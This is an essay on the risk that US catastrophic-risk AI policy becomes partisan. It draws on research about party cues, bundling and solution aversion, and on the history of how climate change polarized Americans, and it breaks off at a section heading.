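# Could AI safety become a partisan issue? The risk of polarization in catastrophic-risk policy

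## What would it mean for AI safety to become a partisan issue?

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It includes technical research, such as how to keep a system under its operators' control, and public policy. People use the term loosely. In *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, the German Marshall Fund includes among the harms the unauthorized collection of personal data, hiring software that penalizes résumés containing the word "women", and AI-engineered bioweapons. Catastrophic-risk policy is much narrower. It consists of the laws, standards and institutions that aim to prevent mass-casualty harm from AI or loss of human control over it. The difference matters in politics because a senator who dislikes rules about biased hiring software may not object to rules about bioweapons, but may still hear both called "AI safety".

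One well-known measure in catastrophic-risk policy is testing frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, before their developers release them. Testers try to get a model to do dangerous things, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. If they succeed, the developer can add safeguards, delay the release or limit who gets access. Governments can require these tests or make them voluntary. In the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), President Donald Trump directed federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners.

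Incident reporting applies after something has gone wrong. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, and companies that fail to do so risk fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is almost identical, according to the German Marshall Fund. Aviation regulators have long used similar reports to learn from near misses and prevent crashes. Neither testing nor reporting is naturally partisan, since conservatives can defend them as national security measures and progressives as a check on very large companies.

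### The argument from early ties

AI safety drew little mainstream political attention before 2023, so few people and groups shaped AI safety policy before the parties had positions on it. These early entrants were researchers, philanthropists, think-tank staff and employees of AI companies, often from overlapping social circles. Many others have joined since. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) identifies six camps in AI politics, including the AI safety camp and a "Tech Right" of venture capitalists and technology executives who hold that regulation protects incumbents and helps China.

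The worry about the early entrants runs like this:

1. Few people work on catastrophic-risk policy, so its public image depends heavily on who they are.
2. They want results, so they work through whoever holds power at the time.
3. Voters and politicians come to see the policy as belonging to that side.
4. The other side opposes it, for reasons that have little to do with its content.
5. The policy fails for want of votes, or the other side reverses it on taking power.

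Anyone who wanted a federal testing rule in 2023 had to persuade the administration then in office, so working with whoever holds power is not a mistake. The argument that this makes AI safety partisan holds only if the association with that administration lasts and then repels people who might otherwise have agreed.

A partisan label can stick to AI safety through bundling, which means joining one policy to others in the same law, campaign or vocabulary so that people judge them together. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and Trump revoked in January 2025, may be an example. It combined the reporting of safety tests with aims on civil rights and collective bargaining. Advocates can also bundle causes themselves. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay, complains that people who call AI the greatest danger of the century also post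 steadily about housing and foreign wars, until a skeptic concludes that safety is one item in a "package deal". The essay contains no survey evidence for this, and its remark that AI safety already looks "kind of left-coded" is an impression.

Voters use party cues, which are signals of where a party or its leaders stand, to form opinions. An own-party cue comes from the party a voter supports and tends to draw the voter toward its position. An other-party cue comes from a party the voter opposes and can push the voter away, especially when affective polarization, or dislike of the other party's supporters regardless of policy views, is strong. A consensus cue signals that leaders of both parties agree. If the parties' cues conflict for long enough, a position can become a partisan marker, which people treat as a sign of party membership and which members of the other party find awkward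 to hold.

Some opponents of regulation make a version of this argument. After the Republican Party (2024) promised in its platform to repeal the Biden AI order, Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, blamed Biden's decision to act without Congress. Thierer said in R Street's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that the move "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed a bipartisan legislative effort that had been gaining ground. Thierer was a critic of the order, so he is not a neutral judge, but he places the damage at the same stage as the safety advocates do.

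The main rival explanation is that the parties divide over what safety policies require, rather than over who supports them. Testing and reporting rules constrain businesses, so Republicans might oppose them no matter who proposed them, and companies that stand to lose money have good reason to encourage that opposition. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* concedes much of this in its account of climate change, where proposed remedies threatened particular industries and resembled things the left already wanted. If this explanation is mostly right, the first people to enter the debate would have gained little by being more tactful. Their choices matter much more if the parties respond mainly to who supports a policy, and in that case a Republican sponsor could save a proposal that would fail with a Democratic one.

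Another objection is that partisan backing doesn't repel people at all. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) argues that when a position is popular and has high salience, meaning that people give it much attention and importance, a partisan who adopts it benefits without hurting the position. One example is Trump's retreat on tariffs under heavy partisan criticism. But the examples are few, and in most of them a president gives up an unpopular policy that voters had already felt or seen. They are weaker evidence about a technical proposal that is new to most voters, which is the situation the early entrants faced.

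### Voters, party elites and the policy itself

Partisan polarization means that the parties move apart on an issue while the members of each party increasingly agree with one another. Disagreement alone does not make an issue partisan. If half the country wants mandatory testing, but Democrats and Republicans are each evenly split, the issue is not partisan.

The usual measure of partisanship is the party gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer. The gap can be large even when the parties are on the same side. If 85 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans favor a rule, the gap is 20 points, but large majorities of both parties want the rule.

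People who ask whether AI safety "has become partisan" may be asking about voters' opinions, the positions of party elites (elected officials, candidates, party leaders and their prominent allies), or what happens to AI safety policy when a new administration takes office. The answers can differ even for the same policy.

| Invented policy | Voters in favor | Members of Congress in favor | When the other party wins the White House |
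|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rule | Democrats 82%, Republicans 78% (gap: 4) | Democrats 90%, Republicans 25% (gap: 65) | The new president revokes it |
| Reporting rule | Democrats 75%, Republicans 35% (gap: 40) | Democrats 85%, Republicans 80% (gap: 5) | It stays in force |
| Research institute | Democrats 70%, Republicans 66% (gap: 4) | Democrats 72%, Republicans 68% (gap: 4) | The new president closes it |

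The testing rule is dropped even though voters hardly differ over it, because Republican officials oppose it and their voters do not care enough about the issue to punish them. The reporting rule survives a 40-point gap among voters because leaders of both parties, perhaps on the advice of security agencies, want to keep it. The research institute closes, although no one opposes it on partisan grounds, because the new president is ending all of the predecessor's projects.

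American evidence from mid-2026 looks most like the testing rule. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*, reported strong support among voters of both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test. Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, though, and such answers don't measure how many people would base their vote on the issue. In June 2026, a reporter for the news outlet NOTUS who set out to record the views of every member of Congress found that they now largely follow party lines. Democrats generally want more guardrails, and most Republicans favor a hands-off approach.

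"Largely" allows for exceptions, some of them prominent. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described a plan by Senators John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, to require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. The pattern may be different in the states. The German Marshall Fund counted nine state bills on developers' transparency, of which Democrats proposed four, Republicans proposed four, and one had sponsors from both parties.

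Policy can also diverge from what party elites have said about it. Trump revoked the Biden AI order on his first day back in office. Just over sixteen months later, he signed Executive Order 14409. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service judged some of the new order's tasks similar to those in the order he had revoked. CIO Dive, a trade publication, called the change a "striking about-face" and attributed it to the debut of Mythos, a powerful model from the company Anthropic. A party can therefore reject a policy and later adopt part of it under another name. Trump's order was weaker, however, since Biden had required companies to hand over test results and Trump only invited them to share their models.

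### Why the American system raises the stakes

Where several parties share power in changing coalitions, other parties can later come to support a policy that began with one of them. The United States has only two parties that can govern, so if one becomes the party of AI safety, power will alternate between it and a party whose members have a reason to oppose AI safety.

A federal bill can also be stopped at many points. It needs a majority in the House of Representatives, usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Courts can still strike down the resulting law. One party rarely controls enough of these points to legislate alone, so most laws need some votes from the other party, which a partisan split removes. In September 2026, Basu thought consensus on federal AI regulation was "almost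 unimaginable" that year and unlikely before early 2029, whichever party won Congress. Any serious bill would have to get past Trump's veto.

Presidents who cannot get a law passed often turn to executive orders, which are instructions to federal agencies and need no vote in Congress. Orders are quick to issue and to undo. A later president can generally revoke or modify any earlier order, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Executive Orders*. The Constitution does not let a president repeal a statute alone, a point the Federation of American Scientists relayed in *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*. The veto points that make a safety law hard to pass while the parties disagree would therefore also protect it once it passed. Federal policy on catastrophic AI risk has so far consisted mostly of orders and voluntary agreements, which have no such protection.

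AI safety laws can pass in state legislatures even if they stall in Congress, because many states have one party in full control. California and New York have passed such laws. Federal preemption would prevent this by stopping states from making or enforcing their own rules. Trump tried to restrict state AI laws by executive order in December 2025. According to the German Marshall Fund, many legal experts expect court challenges arguing that only Congress can preempt state law, but the order may discourage state legislators in the meantime.

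### Chronology, 2023–2026

- **October 2023:** The Biden White House issues the Biden AI order, which obliges developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results.
- **January 2025:** Trump revokes it on his first day back in office, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025).
- **July 2025:** In the Senate, 99 members vote down a moratorium on state AI regulation, as Tech Brew (2025) reported.
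- **December 2025:** Trump signs an order seeking preemption of state AI laws, with an exemption for child safety.
- **June 2026:** The Trump White House issues Executive Order 14409, with voluntary government access to frontier models before their wider release.
- **September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a self-regulation pact that Basu (2026) described in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.
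- **November 2026:** The midterm elections take place after AI-focused super PACs, campaign groups with no spending limit, put in $72.3 million by Gage's count.

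## How does an issue become tied to a party?

The argument from early ties assumes that who backs a policy can change what other people think of it. Political scientists and psychologists tested this claim long before AI safety was a political issue, mostly on issues such as welfare, immigration and trade. The claim holds up fairly well, but the effect can arise in several ways, and a precaution against one may not prevent another.

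### Following one's own party

In the best-known experiment on own-party cues, described in *Party Over Policy*, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen (2003) gave 48 liberal and 31 conservative students, all chosen for their strong political views, an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. Some read about a plan more generous than any in the country, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance and two years of college tuition. Others read about a harsh plan that paid $250 a month and cut families off for life after 18 months. Cohen also varied the plan's backers. In half of the reports, 95 percent of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans supported it, and in the other half the figures were reversed.

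On a seven-point scale, liberals rated the plan 5.46 on average when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 with Democratic backing. Liberals' usual preference for the generous plan and conservatives' usual preference for the harsh one disappeared. The students did not think party had swayed them. Asked what had shaped their opinion, they rated the influence of the plan's details at 5.71 out of 7 and that of the typical Democrat's or Republican's views at 3.25.

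The students do not seem to have skimmed the report and used the party label as a shortcut. Those who saw labels reported reading just as closely as the others, and they remembered about as many details. Labels also changed preferences when Cohen had 31 other conservatives read both plans side by side. Without labels, they preferred the harsh plan by 4.71 to 3.00. When Cohen told them that Republicans supported the generous plan and Democrats the harsh one, they preferred the generous plan by 5.00 to 3.57. Cohen argues that the label changes what people take the policy to be. For example, a Republican would think of a job-training program as teaching skills if the party supported it, but as giving money away if the party opposed it.

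Cohen expects this to work only when a policy is open to interpretation and the party seems relevant to it. Abortion leaves little room for interpretation because most people already know what they think it means, but a rule about testing AI models leaves a lot.

Contrary to the general pattern, students of both political leanings rated the generous plan higher than the harsh one when Republicans backed it (4.94 against 3.70), perhaps because support from an unexpected source counted for more. That would be encouraging for anyone seeking Republican sponsors for AI safety rules, but Cohen had not predicted the result, and the matching difference for Democratic backers was only marginally significant.

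The effects of party and ideology are usually hard to separate. A conservative who agrees with a Republican president about taxes may be following the president or may already hold that view. Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, which gave researchers a way to tell the difference. Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, asked people about policies such as the minimum wage. They told some respondents that Trump held the liberal position, told others that he held the conservative one, and didn't mention him to the rest. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told Trump held. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to do so. So were people who called themselves conservatives, though they should have resisted the liberal cue if ideology guided their views.

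### Recoiling from the other party

In Cohen's reports, support from one party always came with opposition from the other. A liberal who supported the harsh plan might have been following Democrats or reacting against Republicans. In *Polarizing Cues*, Nicholson (2012) separated these two effects during the 2008 presidential campaign, using immigration reform and help with housing foreclosures. Barack Obama and John McCain agreed on both issues, so Nicholson could truthfully attach either candidate's name to the same policy. A control group saw the policy without a candidate's name.

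An endorsement from McCain or Obama did not raise support among voters in his own party, but it did lower support among voters in the opposing party. *Polarizing Cues* (2014), Nicholson's summary for a general audience from the American Journal of Political Science, concluded that presidents are likely to meet opposition to their proposals simply because of their party.

This result is more worrying for early entrants than Cohen's, because if people mainly react against the other side's leaders, a Democratic president's endorsement can lose more support than it gains. If people only followed their own leaders, the endorsement would win over some Democrats and leave Republicans where they were.

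More recent work supports this, but suggests that the effect depends on the type of cue and the policy. In *Uncertain Signals*, Ma and Miles (2025) ran two survey experiments on an invented free-trade agreement. Support fell significantly when respondents learned that their own party opposed the deal or that the other party supported it. Learning that their own party supported it or that the other party opposed it changed little. The negative cues had no significant effect on opinions about tax and youth employment policies. Ma and Miles suspect that negative cues about a trade deal make people anxious about who will lose from it, since hardly anyone can judge such a deal by reading it. A law on frontier AI is also long and technical, with uncertain winners and losers, so it may be closer to a trade agreement than to a youth jobs program, though this is a guess.

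Obama and McCain were also two of the most famous people in the country, at the height of a campaign. Most early entrants in AI safety are obscure. An unknown think-tank researcher sends the public no party cue, whatever the researcher's politics. The danger comes when a party leader takes up the researcher's proposal, or when opponents publicize the researcher's politics.

### Who hears the cue

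Many people pay little attention to politics, and a cue cannot move someone who never hears it. The political scientist John Zaller built a theory of opinion change around this fact in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In its simplest form:

*chance that a message moves someone = chance of hearing it × chance of acting on it once heard*

How closely people follow politics mostly determines how likely they are to hear a political message. Their values and party loyalty determine whether they accept it, and Zaller argued that attentive people are also better at recognizing which messages fit their own side. People then answer survey questions using whichever of the ideas they have absorbed come to mind.

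Suppose half of Democrats and half of Republicans support a new testing rule, and only Democratic leaders talk about it. Their message reaches 20 percent of inattentive people and 80 percent of attentive people. A quarter of those who hear it change their position, Democrats from no to yes and Republicans from yes to no. So 5 percent of inattentive people (0.20 × 0.25) and 20 percent of attentive people (0.80 × 0.25) switch. Because the two parties move in opposite directions, the gap between them grows from zero to 10 points among the inattentive and 40 points among the attentive. The table adds two variations on these invented numbers.

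| Who speaks for the rule | Inattentive voters in favor | Attentive voters in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Only Democratic leaders, and Republicans recoil | Democrats 55%, Republicans 45% (gap: 10) | Democrats 70%, Republicans 30% (gap: 40) |
| Only Democratic leaders, and Republicans ignore them | Democrats 55%, Republicans 50% (gap: 5) | Democrats 70%, Republicans 50% (gap: 20) |
| Leaders of both parties, in agreement | Democrats 55%, Republicans 55% (gap: 0) | Democrats 70%, Republicans 70% (gap: 0) |

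In Zaller's theory, people who reject a message keep their existing opinion. Nicholson found that they can move away from it, which here doubles the gap between the parties. An endorsement from both parties raises support without opening a gap.

The example also shows how an issue can become partisan before most voters notice. If a quarter of the public is attentive, a national poll would show a gap of 17.5 points. Legislators, donors and party activists nearly all belong to the attentive group, where the gap would be 40 points.

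Survey data broadly fit the theory that people take their positions from party leaders. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012), a review of the theory after 20 years, reports that registered voters from the two parties differed most among the best informed, on issues including Iraq, global warming and handguns. Zaller concedes, however, that well-informed people might also reach those positions by reasoning from their own values, without following a leader.

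A stricter test supported only half of the theory. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, used interviews with 3,609 voters during the 1988 Canadian election, which the parties fought over a free-trade agreement with the United States. As Zaller expected, the most politically aware third of voters were more likely to know where the parties stood (65 percent, against 30 percent of the least aware third). But among those who knew, the more aware were no better at matching their opinion on the agreement to their party and values. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that in an intense campaign, almost anyone who hears the parties' positions can make that match. If so, the difference between attentive and inattentive voters would matter most while an issue gets little coverage, and fade once it dominates the news.

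### How a small early lead can decide the sides

On some issues, which party takes up a cause may be close to random. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 4,581 participants, who were divided into separate "worlds". Participants said whether they agreed with a series of statements on social issues. In most worlds, they could first see whether Democrats or Republicans in that world had so far been more likely to agree. Control groups did not see this information.

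The party divisions were much larger where people could see the earlier answers. They were also less predictable, and a position that Republicans supported and Democrats opposed in one world could have the reverse alignment in another. Later participants followed the direction set by whoever happened to answer early.

This comes closest to experimental support for the argument from early ties, because it shows the same issue becoming tied to different parties when the starting conditions differ. A mathematical model in *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* (2025) gives a similar result. In it, a mixed population that is evenly divided over a choice, with no difference between the parties, can split completely along party lines after only a few people switch.

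The experiment probably exaggerates how easily this happens. *The marginal majority effect*, a later analysis of the same data, points out that participants learned which party agreed more but not by how much, so a tiny lead looked the same as a huge one. Real issues also affect people's material interests. If a rule happened to gain more early support among Republicans, that lead might not survive objections from the companies the rule would constrain.

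### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

People may also turn against a cause without taking a cue from anyone. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argued that people doubt a problem exists when they dislike the usual remedy. In one of their experiments, described in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and read about a policy to deal with it. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22 percent of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market, for example through new green technology, 55 percent did. The type of policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

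Campbell and Kay found the same tendency on the left. After reading that looser gun laws were the solution to violent home break-ins, people who favored gun control played down how often the break-ins happened.

The samples were small, between 120 and 188 people per experiment. The design is also ambiguous. Many Republicans know that carbon taxes are a Democratic idea, so they may have reacted to the unnamed sponsor as well as to the tax. Surveys that only measure opinion also can't show whether disbelief in climate change causes opposition to climate policy or the reverse. In a study of party cues on climate policy, Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change went with support for such policies in both parties, but noted that dislike of the policy could be driving the disbelief.

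If solution aversion applies to AI, a conservative who hears "AI could help someone build a bioweapon, so we need a new federal agency" would become less inclined to believe the claim about bioweapons. A Republican spokesperson would not fix that, because the message would still call for a new agency.

### Bundling and the people who do it

Some policies belong together only because the same coalition wants them. No principle obviously connects taxes on the rich with abortion, but Zaller's 2012 review shows that views on the two were linked among the best-informed quarter of registered voters in 2008. In that group, 84 percent of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no restrictions on abortion, compared with 27 percent of those who did not want higher taxes.

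In Zaller's account, a party is an alliance of activists and interest groups, each devoted to its own issue. Gun-rights groups and anti-tax groups, for example, support each other's candidates in return for help with what they care about most. Loyal voters then learn and repeat all of the party's positions, including those they don't feel strongly about. Zaller had earlier argued that science-minded experts led the way in starting new partisan policies, but in the review he withdrew that claim and said that interest groups, political intellectuals and ambitious politicians now seemed more important. This implies that AI safety researchers may have little say over which coalition adopts their cause, or what that coalition adds to it.

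Bundling a policy with others can win it allies but also lose it votes. The Green New Deal, for example, joined climate targets to a jobs guarantee. A voter who likes one policy but dislikes the rest of the package has to accept or reject all of it, and people who never read the bill may know only the package. In Physics Today's *Journalists examine the “solution aversion” response to climate science* (2014), one columnist blames distrust of climate science on its mixing with liberal policy, while another doubts that free-market language would calm the dispute. The doubt is reasonable, because unbundling an issue on paper may come too late once people have learned which side it belongs to.

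### Leaving the expert circle

An issue can go years without being tied to a party because party leaders have no reason to think about it. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), described how small circles of agencies, congressional committees and interest groups run most policy areas. These groups treat their subject as technical and change policy in small steps. When a disaster, a scandal or a new way of describing the subject brings in outsiders, including party leaders, policy can change abruptly.

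Civilian nuclear power is one of their main cases. A small group of officials and companies managed it and presented it as progress until critics recast it as a danger and took the fight to new places, including the courts and the states. Gun policy followed a similar course. At a 1977 convention in Cincinnati, activists shifted the National Rifle Association's focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending gun rights. Gun policy, which officials had treated mostly as crime prevention, became a lasting dispute between the parties.

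Baumgartner and Jones explain when parties can take up an issue, but not which side each will take or whether they will disagree. Advocates who want a law need publicity to get Congress to act, but that publicity ends the protection the issue had while only a circle of experts handled it.

### How far voters follow

The largest effects in this research come from conditions that favor them. Cohen chose students with strong party loyalties and gave them quotations from politicians along with the vote counts. In a follow-up with 29 liberals, Cohen removed the quotations and compared support for a generous plan with and without the information that Democrats opposed it. Support was 5.20 with no party information and 4.07 with Democratic opposition, a gap about half as large as in the original experiment. These studies also record opinions within minutes of the cue, before participants have heard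 a reply or talked to a neighbor. They show that a cue can change people's answers, but not whether the change would last until an election.

The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague in which clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow their party, but encouraging them to think harder did not. The effect of information is hard to reconcile with Cohen's study, in which students had plenty of detail about the policy and still followed their party. Perhaps facts sway strong partisans less than they sway the general public, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

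Party leaders know that they cannot always change voters' minds. Zaller lists racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes as attitudes that politicians could not easily shape and often chose not to challenge. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy acted on the belief that voters would punish him for losing South Vietnam, although polls showed no public commitment to it. Some apparent party cues are therefore politicians' guesses about what their voters will come to think. A party whose voters privately fear AI might drop its opposition to safety rules even if no one had persuaded its leaders.

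Even voters who adopt their party's opinion may not care much about it. Zaller, drawing on work by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, writes that partisans "parrot the party line, but do not vote it". Polls could therefore show a wide party gap on AI rules even if the issue affected almost no one's vote. The gap would still matter to a politician who reads polls and fears a primary challenge.

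### Telling the mechanisms apart

If Democratic leaders backed a testing rule and Republican voters turned against it, each mechanism would imply a different way to win those voters back and a different pattern in the data.

| Mechanism | What should win Republicans back | What a researcher should see |
|---|---|---|
| Own-party cues | A Republican leader endorses the rule | Republican opinion reverses whenever Republican leaders reverse |
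| Other-party cues | Democratic leaders stop promoting it | Republicans turn against the rule before any Republican leader has spoken |
| Solution aversion | A market remedy for the same danger | Belief in the danger itself changes with the remedy |
| Bundling | Congress takes up the rule by itself | Republicans like the rule alone and dislike the package |
| Exit from the expert circle | The subject returns to agencies and drops out of the news | Conflict begins after a shock or a new framing, with little sign of it before |

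Zaller's formula offers a way to test for both kinds of cue. If either is at work, the gap between the parties should be widest among people who follow politics closely, at least while the issue is new. People can show solution aversion without paying attention to party leaders, as long as they have some idea of what the remedy would be, so it should appear even among those who could not name a senator with a view on AI.

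A president who announces a large regulatory package sets off several of these mechanisms at once. Republicans who then object may dislike the president, the regulation or other items in the package, and a poll that measures only approval won't show which. To separate these reasons, researchers have to change one element at a time, such as the sponsor or the remedy, and keep the rest the same.

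## Why did Americans split by party over climate change?

The argument from early ties relies heavily on climate change, because Democrats and Republicans once agreed about it. In a fall 1997 survey of Americans by the psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues, 73 percent of strong Democrats and 68 percent of strong Republicans said that global warming was happening.

The gap is now many times larger. Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025) reports a 42-point gap on whether there is solid evidence of rising temperatures, the recent question closest to the one from 1997. Two other surveys asked whether people are the cause, and the gap was 54 points in Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) and 62 in Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026).

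| Survey | Share who say that | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krosnick and colleagues, 1997 (strong partisans only) | warming is happening | 73% | 68% | 5 |
| Muhlenberg College, fall 2025 | there is solid evidence of warming | 94% | 52% | 42 |
| Gallup, 2001 | human pollution is the main cause | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| Gallup, March 2026 | human pollution is the main cause | 90% | 28% | 62 |
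| Pew Research Center, March 2026 | human activity is the main cause | 75% | 21% | 54 |

Gallup's gap is probably larger than Pew's because the two polls offer different answers. Gallup reports a choice between human pollution and natural changes. Pew also lets people answer that there is no solid evidence of warming or that they are not sure, and 29 percent of Americans gave one of those answers.

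The gap between the parties in Gallup's polling has grown by 42 points since 2001. Republicans became less convinced, which accounts for 24 of those points, and Democrats became more convinced, which accounts for the other 18. Republican backlash can therefore explain only part of the split. Egan and Mullin (2023) point out in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* that national opinion has stalled because the two shifts offset each other. Most of the Republican decline seems to have happened before 2016, as Pew has found no change in Republicans' answers since then.

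The parties are just as divided over policy. In Pew's 2026 poll, 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). The gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade that Pew has asked the question.

### How the alliances formed

Republican leaders in the 1980s did not treat global warming as a left-wing cause. *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, an essay covering 1980 to 2008, notes that Ronald Reagan supported the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, which the Senate ratified unanimously. Reagan's administration also did much to create the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that summarizes climate science. In 1992, the first President Bush supported the UN's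 framework treaty on climate change, and the Senate approved it without a roll call.

But Democrats were already closer to the scientists. Al Gore, then a member of the House, had led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. Environmental groups grew close to Gore and other Democrats, and the essay faults the groups for not seriously trying to find a Republican of similar standing. When Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate in 1992, groups that had mostly stayed out of party politics, such as the Sierra Club, endorsed the ticket.

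On the other side, fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to fight climate policy. They found allies in conservative think tanks, beginning with the Marshall Institute, which published its first skeptical work on climate in 1991. Most conservative think tanks took no public position until about 1996, and the essay suggests that environmentalists might have won some of them over before then.

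The Clinton administration then made two proposals that its opponents could easily attack. A 1993 energy tax covered nuclear and hydroelectric power as well as fossil fuels, and one industry after another won exemptions until the administration dropped it. Members of Congress who had backed the tax did badly in the 1994 elections, when Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years. In July 1997, the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that spared developing countries from binding cuts. That December, Gore flew to Japan to rescue the Kyoto Protocol, which required no such cuts from developing countries. The administration signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate.

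The administration had campaigned publicly for the treaty. Overall opinion barely changed between surveys taken before and after the debate, but strong Democrats moved toward the administration's policy and strong Republicans moved away from it. Party cues would produce this pattern, but conservative think tanks also greatly increased their output during the debate, so the surveys cannot show whether Republicans were reacting against Clinton and Gore or were persuaded by the skeptics.

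### Did Democratic messages cause the backlash?

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that most accounts understate how much the recoil mattered. They combined 172 poll questions into a single measure of climate skepticism, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001 to 2014. They used software to code newspaper coverage for possible influences on opinion, including messages from politicians of each party.

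Merkley and Stecula found that Republican skepticism increased after Democratic cues, not before them. This timing suggests that Democratic politicians were not only responding to growing doubts among Republican voters.

Timing alone cannot establish a cause, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 2,970 people in six conditions, which varied what participants learned about the parties' positions. On a scale from 0 to 1, strong Republicans became about 0.06 more skeptical after a cue that Democrats supported climate science or action. A cue that Republicans were hostile to it had the same effect, and the two cues together raised skepticism by 0.09. A consensus cue did not polarize participants.

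These effects are small, perhaps because participants had already heard politicians argue about the climate for two decades. An experiment on a newer issue might find larger effects. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and do not represent the country. Each side's cue had the same effect, so the experiment does not show that Democrats did more damage than Republicans. The case for putting particular weight on Democrats rests on limited data from two newspapers over about 55 quarters, a small sample for separating influences that often rise together. The quarterly series also begins four years after Kyoto, when Gallup's gap was already 20 points.

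In another experiment, described by RealClimate (2016), messages in favor of climate action made Republicans more opposed to government action and more certain of their opinion. The effects were two to three times as large among those with a strong interest in politics, about a third of the Republicans in the sample. People who follow politics closely know best which party favors climate action, so this fits the idea that Republicans were reacting against the other party. The politically interested may also have had more counterarguments ready.

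Zhehao Wang and others studied a longer period, using county-level data from 1990 to 2024, and concluded that social pressure shaped opinion on climate change much more than the media did. Both findings could be true if politicians' messages start a division that friends and neighbors then keep going, but they imply different remedies. Choosing better messengers could prevent such a division but might do little about one that already exists.

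### The campaign by industry and think tanks

An older account blames an organized campaign. McCright and Dunlap (2003), in *Defeating Kyoto*, note that large majorities of Americans in 1998 polls considered global warming a real problem and wanted the Senate to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, yet the United States never ratified it. They attribute this to conservative think tanks, which worked with a small group of scientists who had links to the fossil fuel industry and publicly criticized mainstream climate research. After Republicans took Congress in the 1994 elections, these scientists became more visible in hearings and in major newspapers.

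In *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016), the sociologist Justin Farrell analyzed two decades of texts from organizations that opposed climate action. He found that those with corporate funding were more likely to produce polarizing material.

Both studies show more about what the campaign did than about how it affected voters. McCright and Dunlap set out to explain why a popular policy failed, and the polls they cite show that the public still supported it. The 95–0 vote is hard to explain with any account centered on conservatives, because every Democrat who voted took the same side. Farrell measured what organizations published, which does not show how many people read it or changed their minds.

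Merkley and Stecula wrote in an essay for a wider audience that there was little evidence of the campaign directly reaching or influencing the public in a meaningful way, according to a summary of the dispute in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*. By their count, people who denied climate change appeared in no more than 25 percent of news articles on the subject between 1984 and 2014.

George Marshall, the founder of the charity Climate Outreach, replied in the Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide* that 25 percent is a lot. Counting articles also treats the two sides' messages as equally persuasive, but a confident performer with a good story will usually persuade more people than a nervous scientist full of caveats. A study of two newspapers would also miss talk radio. One of the many professional skeptics Marshall had interviewed explained their success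 by saying, "We were all across conservative talk radio. Day and night."

Marshall also conceded that environmentalists, as early entrants, had presented climate change as a story of ecological collapse, social justice and self-denial that appealed to their own supporters and funders. They did not mean to alienate anyone, but they had little interest in other people's concerns. He thinks they have since made matters worse by tying climate action to every other progressive cause.

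The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Merkley and Stecula doubt that the campaign influenced the public directly, but a think tank can also persuade Republican politicians, whose statements then reach voters as cues from their own party. In the experiment, those cues worked as well as Democratic ones. *‘The Green New Deal’ as partisan cue* (McConnell, 2022) also treats the two explanations as complementary. However, the campaign probably doesn't fully explain the split, because the gap kept growing after the Global Climate Coalition disbanded in 2001 and the mainstream media stopped presenting the science as an even debate in 2003 and 2004. When Gore released the film *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006, overall opinion did not change, but more Democrats became activists and Republicans became more skeptical.

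### Jobs, places and taxes

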